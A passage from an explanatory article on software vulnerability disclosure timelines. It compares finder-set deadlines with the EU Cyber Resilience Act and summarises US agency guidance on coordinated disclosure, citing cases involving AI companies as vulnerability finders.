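Under a finder's deadline, the flaw becomes public after a set time even if there have been no attacks, whereas the EU's deadline starts only when there is evidence of an attack, and the information goes to the authorities first. If Anthropic published an unpatched flaw and the vendor learned of an attack the next morning, the vendor would have to write the patch and report to the authorities at the same time.

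The Act's wider requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to fix flaws "without delay", but the Act doesn't set a number of days. They will also have to tell the maintainer of an open-source component when they find a flaw in it. This could help with flaws in shared libraries, though maintainers will also get more reports.

### What has the US government said?

US agencies have focused on how vendors should handle reports. In July 2026, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partners in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. They advised suppliers to explain publicly how to report a flaw and to set up procedures for sorting and fixing reported flaws.

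According to SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*, suppliers should aim to acknowledge and assess a report within two or three business days, and should not make every finder sign a confidentiality agreement. The recommended process ends with a coordinated public release, but SecureWorld's summary doesn't give a number of days for it.

The government has also taken part in individual cases. OpenAI and its partners brought in CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force before the PHP flaws became public. Zorz doesn't describe any of these government bodies setting a publication date.
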